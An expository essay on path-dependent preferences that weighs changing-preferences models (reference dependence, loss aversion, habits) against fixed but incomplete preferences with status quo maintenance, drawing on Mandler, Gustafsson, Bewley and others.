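# Path-dependent preferences: changing preferences or incomplete preferences?

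## Choices that depend on history, and two ways to describe them

Path-dependent preferences are preferences, or what look like preferences, that vary with how an agent reached its current situation. Economists study examples such as the endowment effect and status quo bias, in which people tend to hold on to what they already have. Path-dependent preferences also interest philosophers and decision theorists because the standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow them. It gives each agent a single ranking of all the options, regardless of where the agent started.

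Suppose an agent will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni or one with mushrooms, and will trade either of those for a pizza with both toppings. But it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. If it starts with cheese and is offered pepperoni and then mushroom, it ends up with pepperoni, but if it is offered the same two pizzas in the reverse order, it ends up with mushroom. This is called path dependence, which means that what an agent chooses between the same options depends on how it came to face them.

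On the changing-preferences model, getting a pepperoni pizza makes the agent prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and getting a mushroom pizza makes it prefer mushroom to pepperoni. On the incomplete-preferences model, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout but do not rank pepperoni against mushroom, and where they give no ranking the agent keeps what it has, a rule that goes by the name of status quo maintenance. (One can also picture the agent as a committee of a pepperoni lover and a mushroom lover who must both agree to any swap.)

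Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argued that it matters which model is right. Behavioural economists usually let preferences change with a person's endowment (what the person starts out owning), which amounts to treating one person with different endowments as different agents. Mandler objects that many properties of preferences then cannot be tested empirically, and that nobody can judge whether the person's decisions leave the person better or worse off. If preferences are instead fixed and incomplete, keeping what one has is consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect people to stop doing so over time.

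### Preference as judgement, preference as choice

The word "preference" has two meanings, and the dispute makes sense only if we keep them separate. A preference can be an agent's judgement that one option is better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word this way, to mean a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference can also be a pattern in behaviour. Many economists, following a proposal Paul Samuelson made in 1938, have defined preference through choice. On the simplest version, an agent reveals that x is at least as good as y if it picks x from a menu that also contains y.

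Under that definition, the pizza agent is indifferent. It has picked pepperoni when it could have had mushroom, and mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, so each is at least as good as the other. If the economist instead records choices separately for each starting point, the agent reveals a preference for pepperoni from one starting point and for mushroom from the other, which is the changing-preferences model. Either way, the economist can never find an unranked pair. The agent ends up with some pizza whatever it thinks, so if it faces every possible menu, its revealed preferences will cover every pair. The definition therefore makes the incomplete-preferences model impossible to state, but doesn't refute it.

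Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* (2025) treats choice and preference as separate concepts. An agent can keep x when it owns x, and keep z when it owns z, without having judged either better. Mandler adds that calling such pairs "indifferent" creates another problem. Suppose z contains slightly more of every good than w, and the agent cannot rank either of them against a quite different bundle x. If unranked pairs count as indifferent, the agent is indifferent between w and x and between x and z, yet strictly prefers z to w. Indifference is then not transitive, though we would expect "equally good" to be.

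Defining preference as judgement has a drawback, because judgements are harder to observe than purchases. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, offer something in between. On their definition, a person prefers a to b if, when shown both, the person expresses an intuitive attraction to a (or an equal attraction to both), and this attraction remains stable over a reasonable span of time and through irrelevant changes of context. Experiments can then test whether someone's preferences cover every pair. Cailloux and Destercke count a change as irrelevant if it leaves the description of the options unchanged. So if that description omits who already holds what, the pizza agent has incomplete preferences by definition. A defender of changing preferences would reply that what one already owns is a good reason for attraction to shift.

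Some philosophers hold that only creatures with minds, and not machines or institutions, have preferences in the proper sense. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour. The functionalist sense is enough for comparing the two models, because they require only something in the agent that guides its choices and that may be missing for some pairs of options.

### Completeness, transitivity and utility

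Write x ≽ y for "the agent judges x at least as good as y". The other notions follow from this one relation:

- The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- It is indifferent, written x ∼ y, if both hold.
- If neither holds, x and y form a preferential gap.

Preferences are complete if, for every pair x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. They are transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z.

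A utility function u represents the preferences if it gives each option a number such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). A utility function can represent only complete and transitive preferences, because the relation ≥ on numbers is itself complete and transitive. If there are finitely many options, these two conditions are also sufficient, because we can assign each option the number of options that it is at least as good as. The conditions may not be sufficient if there are infinitely many options. Mandler's example is an agent for whom any increase in one good, however small, outweighs any increase in another. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them.

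Under the incomplete-preferences model the pizza agent has no utility function either, though numbers can partly represent its preferences. If cheese is 1, pepperoni 2, mushroom 3 and both toppings 4, then whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. The same is true if the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom are swapped. But either assignment adds a preference between pepperoni and mushroom that the agent doesn't have, and giving them the same number adds an indifference that it doesn't have.

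Sources disagree about whether completeness is a reasonable demand. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed it when they put expected utility theory on its modern footing, though they thought it a very dubious idealisation, as Cailloux and Destercke point out. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, calls the axiom neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* takes a position in between, arguing that systems with gaps in their preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that close them.

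### Telling a gap from indifference

An agent may prefer neither of two options because it is indifferent between them or because it has a gap between them. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. A person who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will prefer one of them if it comes with an extra cent, whereas an agent with a gap still prefers neither option after one is slightly improved.

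The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither career better than the other. If the person were indifferent, the two careers would be equally good, so a slight increase in the lawyer's pay should make the legal career better than the clarinet career. But on reconsidering, the person feels no more drawn to the law than before. So the person isn't indifferent, and since they didn't prefer either career, the two must be unranked. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

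Gustafsson builds the test into the meaning of a gap, using small worsenings ("sourings") instead of improvements. If two options form a gap, then at least one of them has a slightly worse version that still forms a gap with the other. He points out that without some such condition, the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical content. We could relabel all the indifferences of an agent with complete preferences as gaps, and the agent would be no easier to exploit.

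Mandler thinks gaps in preferences are much more common than indifference. Under the textbook assumptions about goods (more is better, and preferences vary continuously), exact indifference is rare, because a person is indifferent between only a vanishingly small share of all pairs of bundles. Yet people often say "I don't mind", as Jamie and Pat do when they are picking a film and each tells the other to choose. Most of these people probably can't rank the options. The argument is strongest for goods that can be finely divided, which films can't be, and some people really are indifferent.

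The small-improvement test can distinguish a preference gap from indifference, but not from a changed preference. If the pizza agent holds mushroom and a trader offers pepperoni with a few extra slices on top, an indifferent agent would accept, so an agent that refuses isn't indifferent. It could be refusing because it has a gap between the two pizzas, or because its preferences changed when it received the mushroom pizza and it now prefers mushroom by more than a few slices of pepperoni are worth.

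### What the small-improvement argument needs

The inference from L⁺ ≻ L and L ∼ C to L⁺ ≻ C assumes a form of transitivity. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much transitivity the argument uses. They treat the small improvement as one of three small amendments. The other two make an option slightly worse or change it in a way that leaves the agent indifferent.

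Their example of a neutral change involves a music lover who has no preference between the 1966 Bayreuth performance of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She is indifferent between Dylan's first and second Amsterdam concerts, but she prefers the second to the opera because Dylan sang one particularly bleak song that night. If she were indifferent between the opera and the first concert, she would also have to be indifferent between the opera and the second. She isn't, so the opera and the first concert are unranked.

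Each version requires a different part of transitivity. The improvement version requires that if x is better than y and y is equal to z, then x is better than z. The worsening version requires that if x is equal to y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. The Dylan case requires indifference to be transitive. Van Hees and colleagues prove that each condition is both necessary and sufficient for its version to work on the three options concerned.

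Somebody who doubts transitivity can therefore accept every judgement in the careers example and still have complete preferences. Suppose the person is indifferent between law and clarinet, is indifferent between improved law and clarinet, and prefers improved law to law. Every pair is then ranked. There is also no cycle of strict preferences, and both improved law and clarinet are best options because each is at least as good as everything else on the list. For this reason, van Hees and colleagues deny that the argument by itself establishes incompleteness. Raleigh (2023) similarly argues in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* that the argument works only for those who already have some independent reason to prefer transitivity to completeness. Anyone more attached to completeness can use the same judgements to reject transitivity instead.

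This looks right, but the two ways out are not equally easy to defend. Van Hees and colleagues also consider Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition than transitivity. It requires that if a chain of "at least as good as" judgements leads from x down to y, the agent does not strictly prefer y to x. Under that condition, a small amendment still shows that there is a gap among the three options, though not always where the gap is. The condition also excludes every cycle that contains a strict preference. The complete ranking of the careers violates it, because law is as good as the clarinet and the clarinet is as good as improved law, yet improved law is better than law. So if these cases raise a problem for rational choice at all, they may raise it only for the person whose ranking is complete.

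An apparent gap in preferences may not be real, since the would-be lawyer may have a ranking and not have found it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes among incompleteness that reflection would resolve in exactly one way, incompleteness that could be resolved in several ways, and incompleteness that nothing would resolve. Cailloux and Destercke similarly distinguish a real absence of ranking from a complete ranking that an observer doesn't know, and they show that the difference affects what the observer can infer. If an observer learns that nothing among a, b and c is better than a, and the agent's preferences are complete and strict, the observer can infer that the agent prefers a to both b and c. If there may be real gaps, the observer can infer only that the agent prefers neither b nor c to a. The incomplete-preferences model needs real gaps, because if the pizza agent had a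 hidden ranking of the toppings, one of its two refusals would be a mistake.

### Money pumps

Much of the case for transitivity rests on the money pump, a series of choices that leaves an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have kept. The simplest one uses a cycle in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent will pay one unit of money for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but is three units poorer, and the trader can start over. In Gustafsson's version, the trader is a dean with three contracts to offer a new hire: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The new hire slips the dean $20 for each exchange and ends up with the original contract,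 $60 poorer.

An agent that knows the whole series in advance can escape this version. It sees that if it took B, it would go on to pay for A, so it stops once it holds C, having paid one unit for something it prefers to A. Gustafsson requires that the victim of a money pump know what is coming, since losing to somebody better informed needn't be irrational, and he gives a version that meets this requirement. The agent holds A. The trader first offers to let it keep A for a small fee and end the trading. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C. At the last step it would take C, which it prefers to A. Knowing this, it would take B at the step before, since it prefers B to C. The opening offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and A minus a small fee. The agent prefers A to B by more than the fee, so it pays to keep A.

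The agent's preferences stay constant in all these examples. If they changed between offers, the agent could lose the same three units without having a cycle at any single moment, and the argument against cycles would not apply. The pizza agent loses nothing to a trader who offers pepperoni for mushroom and mushroom for pepperoni, because it turns both offers down. The researcher John Wentworth makes the general point in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). According to so-called coherence theorems, an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it had a utility function. Wentworth says these theorems implicitly assume that preferences are not path-dependent, and that without this assumption a system can be impossible to exploit and still have no equivalent utility function.

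### Two look-alikes

Some choices vary with the past for reasons unrelated to either model, such as the agent having learned something. A diner who gives up mushrooms after reading about a case of poisoning still wants the same things from a pizza but has a new belief about mushrooms. Menus can also change beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a guest stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Tea and going home were options both times, so one natural reading is that the offer of cocaine changed what the guest believed about the visit. Similarly, an eager trader may make the pizza agent wonder what is wrong with the pizza on offer. A fair comparison gives agents with different histories the same information and checks whether they still choose differently.

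The options may also have changed. A pizza that has sat on the agent's plate for twenty minutes is cold. A tenant who refuses an identical flat across the street may only want to avoid the work of moving. A single complete and unchanging ranking can explain such choices if the options it ranks include details like whether the pizza is cold and whether the tenant has to move.

This move needs a limit, because any two outcomes can be described as different. "Pepperoni that I had all along" and "pepperoni that I swapped for" are different descriptions, and with enough such distinctions every apparent inconsistency disappears, including cycles. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The rule allows for differences that aren't physical. Staying at home instead of going to Rome may differ from staying at home instead of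 going mountaineering, since the second can involve cowardice and a person may reasonably care about that. A grandmother's ring and its exact copy would presumably count as different too. It is much harder to find a difference worth caring about between two identical pepperoni pizzas, one of which arrived first. If there is none, an agent that keeps whichever topping it received faces the same options each time, and either its preferences have changed or they never ranked the toppings.

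## Preferences that change with history

On the changing-preferences model, an agent has many rankings of the same options, and its history determines which one applies. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, set this out for a consumer choosing among bundles of goods. Each possible reference point r, usually the bundle the consumer already has, comes with its own relation ≽ᵣ, where x ≽ᵣ y means that the consumer, starting from r, judges x at least as good as y. Each relation is complete and transitive, so a consumer whose reference point never changed would behave like the standard consumer in economics textbooks.

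The pizza agent needs at least two orderings, one for each topping it might hold. Both put cheese at the bottom and the pizza with both toppings at the top, and they differ only in how they rank pepperoni and mushroom. We don't know how the agent ranks those two while it still holds cheese, but this doesn't affect the trades described earlier, because nobody offers it a choice between the two.

We can't predict anything from a family of orderings until we add a law that specifies which ordering applies when. One such law makes the ordering depend on what the agent owns, and another makes it depend on what he usually consumes. Munro and Sugden give the example of a man who buys a newspaper every morning. As he walks up to the news-stand, he doesn't own a paper, but he is used to having one. If his reference point is what he owns, getting the paper is a gain. If it is what he usually consumes,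 going without the paper is a loss, and a theory in which losses matter more than gains predicts that he will pay more for the paper than if it were a gain.

### Loss aversion

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed the best-known version of the model. What drives the change is a shift in the reference point, and their central assumption is that losses relative to that point affect preferences more than gains do. In the simplest form, constant loss aversion, the value of a bundle x from reference point r is the sum, over all goods i, of

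- uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(rᵢ), if x contains at least as much of good i as r does;
- λ × [uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(rᵢ)], if x contains less of it.

Here uᵢ is the ordinary utility of good i, and λ is the coefficient of loss aversion, a number greater than 1. (It can also differ from good to good.)

Suppose a person gets as much utility from a mug as from $5, and λ is 2 for both mugs and money, so losses count double. If they buy the mug at price p, they gain 5 and lose 2p, so they will pay at most $2.50. If they own the mug and sell it at price p, they gain p and lose 10, so they will accept no less than $10. If they don't own the mug and someone offers to give them either the mug or some cash, both options are gains, so they take the cash if it is more than $5. The same mug therefore has three different values, depending on where the person starts. Similarly, the pizza agent swaps pepperoni for mushroom only if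 it values mushroom more than twice as much as pepperoni.

If the coefficient of loss aversion, λ, is fixed at 2, the selling price is four times the buying price for small and large transactions alike. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) makes the same point about a related model, where a fixed coefficient gives no reason for the gap between the two prices to disappear at any scale of transaction. If the gap does disappear, λ must have moved towards 1, and the law of change has to explain that movement.

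Munro and Sugden object to adding up gains and losses good by good. A person might hesitate to swap chocolate for cola but happily swap Cadbury chocolate for Nestlé, and no additive formula can produce that pattern. In some versions, it is also true that only the size of a gain or loss matters, not how much of the good the person has in total. Under those versions, somebody who trades a few apples for a few oranges and gets used to the new bundle faces the same gains and losses as before, so they repeat the trade until they have no apples left. Munro and Sugden's own theory drops the additive formula. It keeps ordinary preferences at each reference point, lets the reference point move with every trade, and forbids cycles of pairwise choice.

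Reference points can change quickly. Owning a mug for a few minutes can be enough to make someone favour it. Munro and Sugden describe this as a kind of myopia, because the owner refuses to swap the mug for a chocolate bar that they would prefer almost as soon as they had it.

### Habits

In models of habit formation, past consumption changes a person's preferences, and the change usually takes longer. In Robert Pollak's 1970 model, the consumer needs a certain amount of each good, and that amount rises with how much of the good they consumed in the previous period. Only consumption above the needed amount yields utility.

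A person has $100 a month to spend on coffee and everything else. Coffee costs $1 a cup, and the amount they need is half of what they drank last month. They buy that amount first, then split the remaining money evenly between more coffee and other things. Starting with no habit, they drink 50 cups in the first month, 62.5 in the second and about 65.6 in the third, and consumption levels off just under 67, even though their income and the price of coffee stay the same. If the price then doubles, they cut back to about 42 cups at first and to about 33 in the end. In models like this, people respond more to a price change in the long run than in the short run, because the habit takes time to wear off.

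In this example, the effect of history also wears off. Someone who begins with a 100-cup habit drinks 75 cups in the first month and also ends up at just under 67. The pizza agent, by contrast, keeps its topping no matter how many offers it gets. In the long run, the coffee drinker behaves like someone with fixed preferences who spends two-thirds of the money on coffee at any price. In 1971, Christian von Weizsäcker studied when we can treat this kind of long-run demand as the product of a single stable utility function.

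### Tastes that change with time alone

Preferences can also change because time passes. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next. Nothing they did or owned in the meantime caused the switch. In a model of this kind, a person has a separate preference ordering for each date, and someone who foresees the switch may restrict their later choices in advance.

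This doesn't explain the pizza agent. Suppose it prefers pepperoni on Monday and mushroom on Tuesday. If it starts with cheese and a trader offers pepperoni on Monday and mushroom on Tuesday, it accepts both and ends up with mushroom. If the trader reverses the order, the agent takes mushroom on Monday, refuses pepperoni on Tuesday and again ends up with mushroom. To separate drift from path dependence, we can give two otherwise identical agents different pizzas and offer each a swap on the same day. If only time matters, they will want the same pizza.

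### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) rejected the idea that history changes preferences. They proposed assuming that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In their view, an economist who explains behaviour by a change in taste has stopped looking for the cause too early.

Their main example is a person who listens to a lot of good music and comes to want more of it. The person's utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. The person produces appreciation from listening time and "music capital", a stock of skill built up by past listening and education. U stays the same, but each unit of appreciation takes less time as the stock grows.

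Whether experience leads a person to spend more time on music depends on how much more appreciation they want when each unit takes less time. Suppose a novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening and listens for four hours a week. With experience, an hour yields two units. If the person now wants ten units a week, they listen for five hours, but if they want only six, they listen for three. Time spent on music is therefore more likely to rise with experience if demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to the time each unit takes.

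Past heroin use depletes the stock, so a dose produces less euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, they take more heroin while getting less euphoria. Stigler and Becker infer that taxes and the imprisonment of dealers should have relatively little effect on addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods, and much more effect on the use of beneficially addictive goods such as music. In 1988, Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea into a theory of rational addiction, in which people know that today's consumption will change how much they get out of tomorrow's, and plan accordingly. Two people with the same tastes but slightly different pasts can then end up as an abstainer and an addict.

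An article in Mises Daily argues that Stigler and Becker eliminated changes in taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in consumption capital. This is partly right, because if we describe the options as hours of listening instead of units of appreciation, the person's ranking does change as the stock grows, and we could write the theory as a family of orderings with one for each level of music capital. But the theory also specifies what builds up the stock and makes predictions about prices and education that could turn out false. Stigler and Becker accept that their hypothesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. It seems least useful for explaining the endowment effect, since people who are given a mug don't become much better at appreciating it in a few minutes.

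### Mandler's objections

Mandler's objections start from the way the model divides one person into distinct agents. If I have a separate preference ordering for each endowment, then what I choose as a pepperoni owner needn't be evidence of what I would choose as a mushroom owner.

If preferences change with history, assumptions such as transitivity are hard to test. A series of swaps reveals a cycle only if the person's preference ordering stays the same throughout, but each swap changes what the person owns and so may change the ordering. An apparent cycle could then come from three different orderings, each of them transitive. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of *Economics without Preferences*, writes that behavioural economics "courts unfalsifiability" by positing a separate preference at every decision. The legal scholar Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference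 Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, is much more sympathetic to the idea that people construct their preferences as they go. But Hill also thinks that rational choice theory is close to a tautology if people have orderings only at the moment of choice.

*Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set* (Bleichrodt 2006) identifies preferences that choices can't reveal. Suppose a patient's current treatment gives 10 more years of life if they have disease A and 15 if they have disease B. One new treatment would give 8 and 12 years, and another would give 10 and 9. The patient can always stay on the current treatment and always will, so we never see a choice between the two new ones from this starting point. If the current treatment stopped being available, we could watch the patient choose, but the reference point might have changed too. Bleichrodt concludes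 that if the reference point is always one of the available options, preferences defined by choice must be incomplete, because they don't cover pairs in which both options are worse than the reference point. Anyone who says the orderings are complete therefore has to rely on judgements that no choice reveals.

Mandler's remaining objection concerns welfare. Suppose the pizza agent accidentally gets mushroom instead of its pepperoni. It is worse off by its old ordering but better off by its new one. If neither ordering has priority, nobody can say whether the accident harmed it. Mandler adds that this makes behaviour harder to predict. People are more likely to abandon a way of deciding if it harms them, so predicting when they will abandon it requires knowing what counts as harm.

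### Testing a law of change

A defender of the model can reply that the orderings can be related. In the loss-aversion formula, a single set of utilities and a single λ generate the ordering for every endowment, so choices made from one starting point are evidence about choices from another. In the mug example, the buying price and the cash equivalent imply a selling price of $10. If the person sells for $6, the formula with those numbers is wrong.

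Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, study how much a law has to specify before data can refute it. They prove that if we can't predict a consumer's reference points from the available data, reference-dependent preferences can fit any record of prices and purchases. We can suppose that whatever the person bought was their reference point, and that they disliked losses so much that no other affordable bundle looked better.

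Knowing the reference points isn't enough to test the model either, if the orderings can vary freely between them. Only purchases made from exactly the same reference point can then contradict one another, which is Mandler's complaint in mathematical form. Blow and Crawford show that the model becomes testable if it also has constant sensitivity, meaning that the ranking of two bundles depends on which goods are gains and which are losses, not on how far the reference point is from either bundle. The formula for constant loss aversion has this property.

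They apply their method to records of New York cabdrivers, many of whom choose their own hours. Earlier work had found that drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour, as if they went home after reaching a daily target. Henry Farber estimated these targets as hidden quantities and got unstable results. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng used the same data but, following an idea of Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, based the targets on the earnings and hours that drivers could reasonably expect. Crawford and Meng's estimates were stable. The expectations law also makes the distinctive prediction that drivers should work more when they have foreseen a rise in earnings, but may stop early when good earnings take them by surprise.

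Blow and Crawford found that most drivers made choices that no fixed ranking of earnings and hours could fully explain, while reference-dependent preferences could explain almost all the choices of most drivers. This comparison favors the reference-dependent model, which is more flexible and would also fit more random data. When Blow and Crawford corrected for flexibility, neither model did better overall, though the reference-dependent model did better for a significant fraction of drivers. Targets for hours also mattered more than targets for earnings, which most earlier work had focused on.

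So the claim that changing preferences are untestable is too broad. It holds for theories that leave the reference point open, as Tversky and Kahneman's original theory did, but not for theories that fix the reference point in advance and limit what it can do. Experimenters can test more than Blow and Crawford's theorems allow for ordinary purchases, because they can hand out endowments and offer choices that no shop would. The complaint about distinct agents is also weaker, since the supposed agents now share their utilities and differ only in where they start. Bleichrodt's unobservable pairs remain a problem for anyone who defines preference by choice.

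### Better off by which ordering?

A testable law doesn't answer the welfare objection. We can use it to predict that a person will pay $2.50 for a mug and sell it for $10, but not to determine how much the mug is worth when we are deciding whether they should have it. The same question arises in public policy. Mandler points out in *Economics without Preferences* that people consistently value preventing a little extra pollution much more than cleaning up a little existing pollution. Practical economists have tended to use the smaller figure, which biases their advice against public goods such as clean air.

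One response is to add a standard for judging outcomes to the model. Bleichrodt does this in a special case of the theory, where utility has a basic part that can measure how good an outcome is and a psychological part that includes loss aversion. Suppose pepperoni has a basic utility of 10, mushroom has 12, and λ is 2. The agent with pepperoni refuses to swap because the gain of 12 is smaller than the loss, which counts as 20. By the basic measure, refusing leaves the agent 2 worse off. Stigler and Becker also have a standard, because their utility function never changes. By that standard, a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use.

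Choices alone can't show that either standard is right. If giving up pepperoni really hurts, it is unclear why that hurt shouldn't count. And if we judge the agent by basic utility, we are saying that it has one complete underlying ranking that loss aversion interferes with, not that its preferences have changed.

But Mandler's claim that welfare judgements become impossible is a little too strong. When all of an agent's orderings agree, we can judge its welfare without choosing among them. We can say that the pizza agent is better off if it swaps pepperoni for a pizza with both toppings, because it prefers that pizza both before and after the swap. The orderings disagree about a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, so we can't judge that swap without some further standard.

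## Fixed preferences with gaps, and rules for choosing across them

On the incomplete-preferences model, the agent's preferences stay the same whatever it owns and whatever it has done, but they leave some pairs of options unranked. We can write such preferences down with a set U of utility functions instead of a single one:

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) for every u in U.

This is the unanimity representation. If U contains only one function, the preferences are complete. If it contains several and they disagree about x and y, the agent has a gap between the two. (In some versions, x also counts as better if at least one function ranks it higher and none ranks it lower.)

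We need both functions from earlier to represent the pizza agent's preferences exactly, one that assigns 2 to mushroom and 3 to pepperoni and one that swaps those numbers. A small improvement doesn't settle the choice because the functions can still disagree. If a few extra slices add 0.1 to the value of the pepperoni pizza, its value is 3.1 to mushroom's 2 on one function but 2.1 to mushroom's 3 on the other. The preferences are automatically transitive, because if every function ranks x above y and y above z, every function ranks x above z.

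In 1962, Robert Aumann studied preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory except completeness. He showed that a single utility function can represent them in one direction. It always gives the preferred lottery a higher number, but it can also give one lottery a higher number when neither is preferred. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences in both directions, for a broad class of prizes.

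### Several values, several probabilities

A person's preferences can have gaps because they care about several things and have no exact rate for trading one off against another. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) describes people who regard more than one utility function as a reasonable basis for a decision, and who leave options unranked when those functions rank them differently.

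Suppose someone thinks that an extra hour of driving costs them at least $10 and at most $40, but can't be more precise. They are offered a job like their current one, except that it pays more and adds an hour of driving a day. If it pays $5 a day more, they prefer their current job, and if it pays $50 more, they prefer the new one. If it pays $25 more, they have no preference. In the unanimity representation, U contains one function for each value of the hour from $10 to $40.

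More thought may or may not narrow the range. In the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler argues that even a well-informed person with clear alternatives may have no best choice, because they may have no true preference to discover.

Gaps can also come from beliefs. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley's agent has a set of probability distributions and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. Where the probabilities are known, all the distributions in the set assign the same probabilities, so the agent's preferences are complete.

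For example, a ticket pays $100 if a certain candidate wins, and someone puts the probability of a win between 0.4 and 0.6. If they care only about expected money, they prefer the ticket to any sum below $40 and prefer any sum above $60 to the ticket. For sums between those amounts, they have no preference either way.

Bewley uses this to explain why people rarely bet outside casinos and race tracks, even though they often disagree. If one person thinks the candidate has a 50% chance and another thinks 60%, standard theory implies that they should be willing to bet with each other. But if their ranges are 40–60% and 50–70%, no odds would make both prefer betting to not betting. They will bet only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest. Suspicion could also explain the lack of bets, since somebody who offers a bet may know something the other person doesn't. Bewley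 finds this explanation hard to reconcile with how fond people usually are of their own decisions.

Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought other axioms also described real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices are so hypothetical or complicated that a person might reasonably decline to make them. Someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble when the chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact chances at which they would switch. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

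### Why preferences aren't enough

An agent with complete preferences takes the best option on the menu, and if several options tie for best, it doesn't matter which one it takes. An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no best option. They only rule out options that are worse than something else on the menu. If the pizza agent can have cheese, pepperoni or mushroom, we know it won't take cheese, but we can't say whether it will take pepperoni or mushroom. As Bewley puts it, we can't predict decisions from knowledge of preferences alone.

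How the agent chooses still matters, because an arbitrary choice now can affect what happens later. Suppose the agent prefers a pepperoni pizza with extra slices (A+) to the same pizza without them (A), and can't rank a mushroom pizza (B) against either. If it swaps unranked options freely, it may trade A+ for B and then B for A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a pizza it likes less than the one it started with.

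The model therefore needs a choice policy, a rule for choosing between options that the agent's preferences don't rank. The four most relevant policies here all follow the agent's preferences wherever it has any.

### Random choice and status quo maintenance

The simplest policy is to choose at random. If the agent tosses a coin for each unranked swap, it has one chance in four of making both of the bad trades just described. Its behaviour is unpredictable but not path-dependent, because its chance of choosing each of two pizzas is the same whichever one it already holds.

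Under status quo maintenance, the agent gives up what it has only for something it definitely prefers. This produces the following choices:

- If it holds A and is offered A+, it takes A+.
- If it holds A and is offered B, it keeps A.
- If it holds B and is offered A+, it keeps B.

Of the agent's three choices, only A+ over A reflects a preference. The other two, A over B and B over A+, come from the policy, and the agent made them while holding different pizzas. An observer who treats every choice as a preference will wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences form a cycle.

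The agent also won't complete this cycle, because going from A+ back to A by way of B would require trading A+ for B, which it refuses to do. In the *Introduction*, Mandler concludes that it is reasonable to require preferences to be transitive but not choices, because here the intransitive choices protect the agent from a harmful series of trades.

Status quo maintenance also creates a gap between buying and selling prices without any aversion to losses. The person with the shorter commute will take on the extra hour only for more than $40 a day. If they already have the longer commute, they will give up less than $10 a day to be rid of it. Mandler describes a shortcut for such decisions, which is to check only the utility function that values the change least. If the change is an improvement according to that function, it is an improvement according to the others too. The person therefore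 values the hour at $40 when deciding whether to add it and at $10 when deciding whether to remove it.

### Bewley's inertia assumption

Bewley calls this policy inertia. A person following it accepts a new alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. He says explicitly that rationality doesn't require inertia. Moving to an option that is unranked against the status quo would be equally rational, so inertia is an additional assumption that is consistent with rationality.

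The status quo is harder to define than it looks. In economic theory, a fully rational agent makes one plan at the start of its life that covers everything that could happen, so in a sense nothing is ever new. Bewley offers three ways around this problem. In the simplest, new alternatives are complete surprises, meaning that the agent had assigned them probability zero. The status quo is then whatever the agent was planning to do, and the agent changes its plan only if the new one is better according to every probability distribution in its set.

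In another version, the agent foresees the new alternatives but can still tell them apart from the old ones, and its lifetime plan uses them only where doing so is an improvement. Bewley proves that a plan can have this property without being worse than any other available plan, if the new choices are suitably independent of everything else in the agent's life. In the loosest version, people can't plan for every possibility, so they make approximate plans as they go and abandon a plan only for something better.

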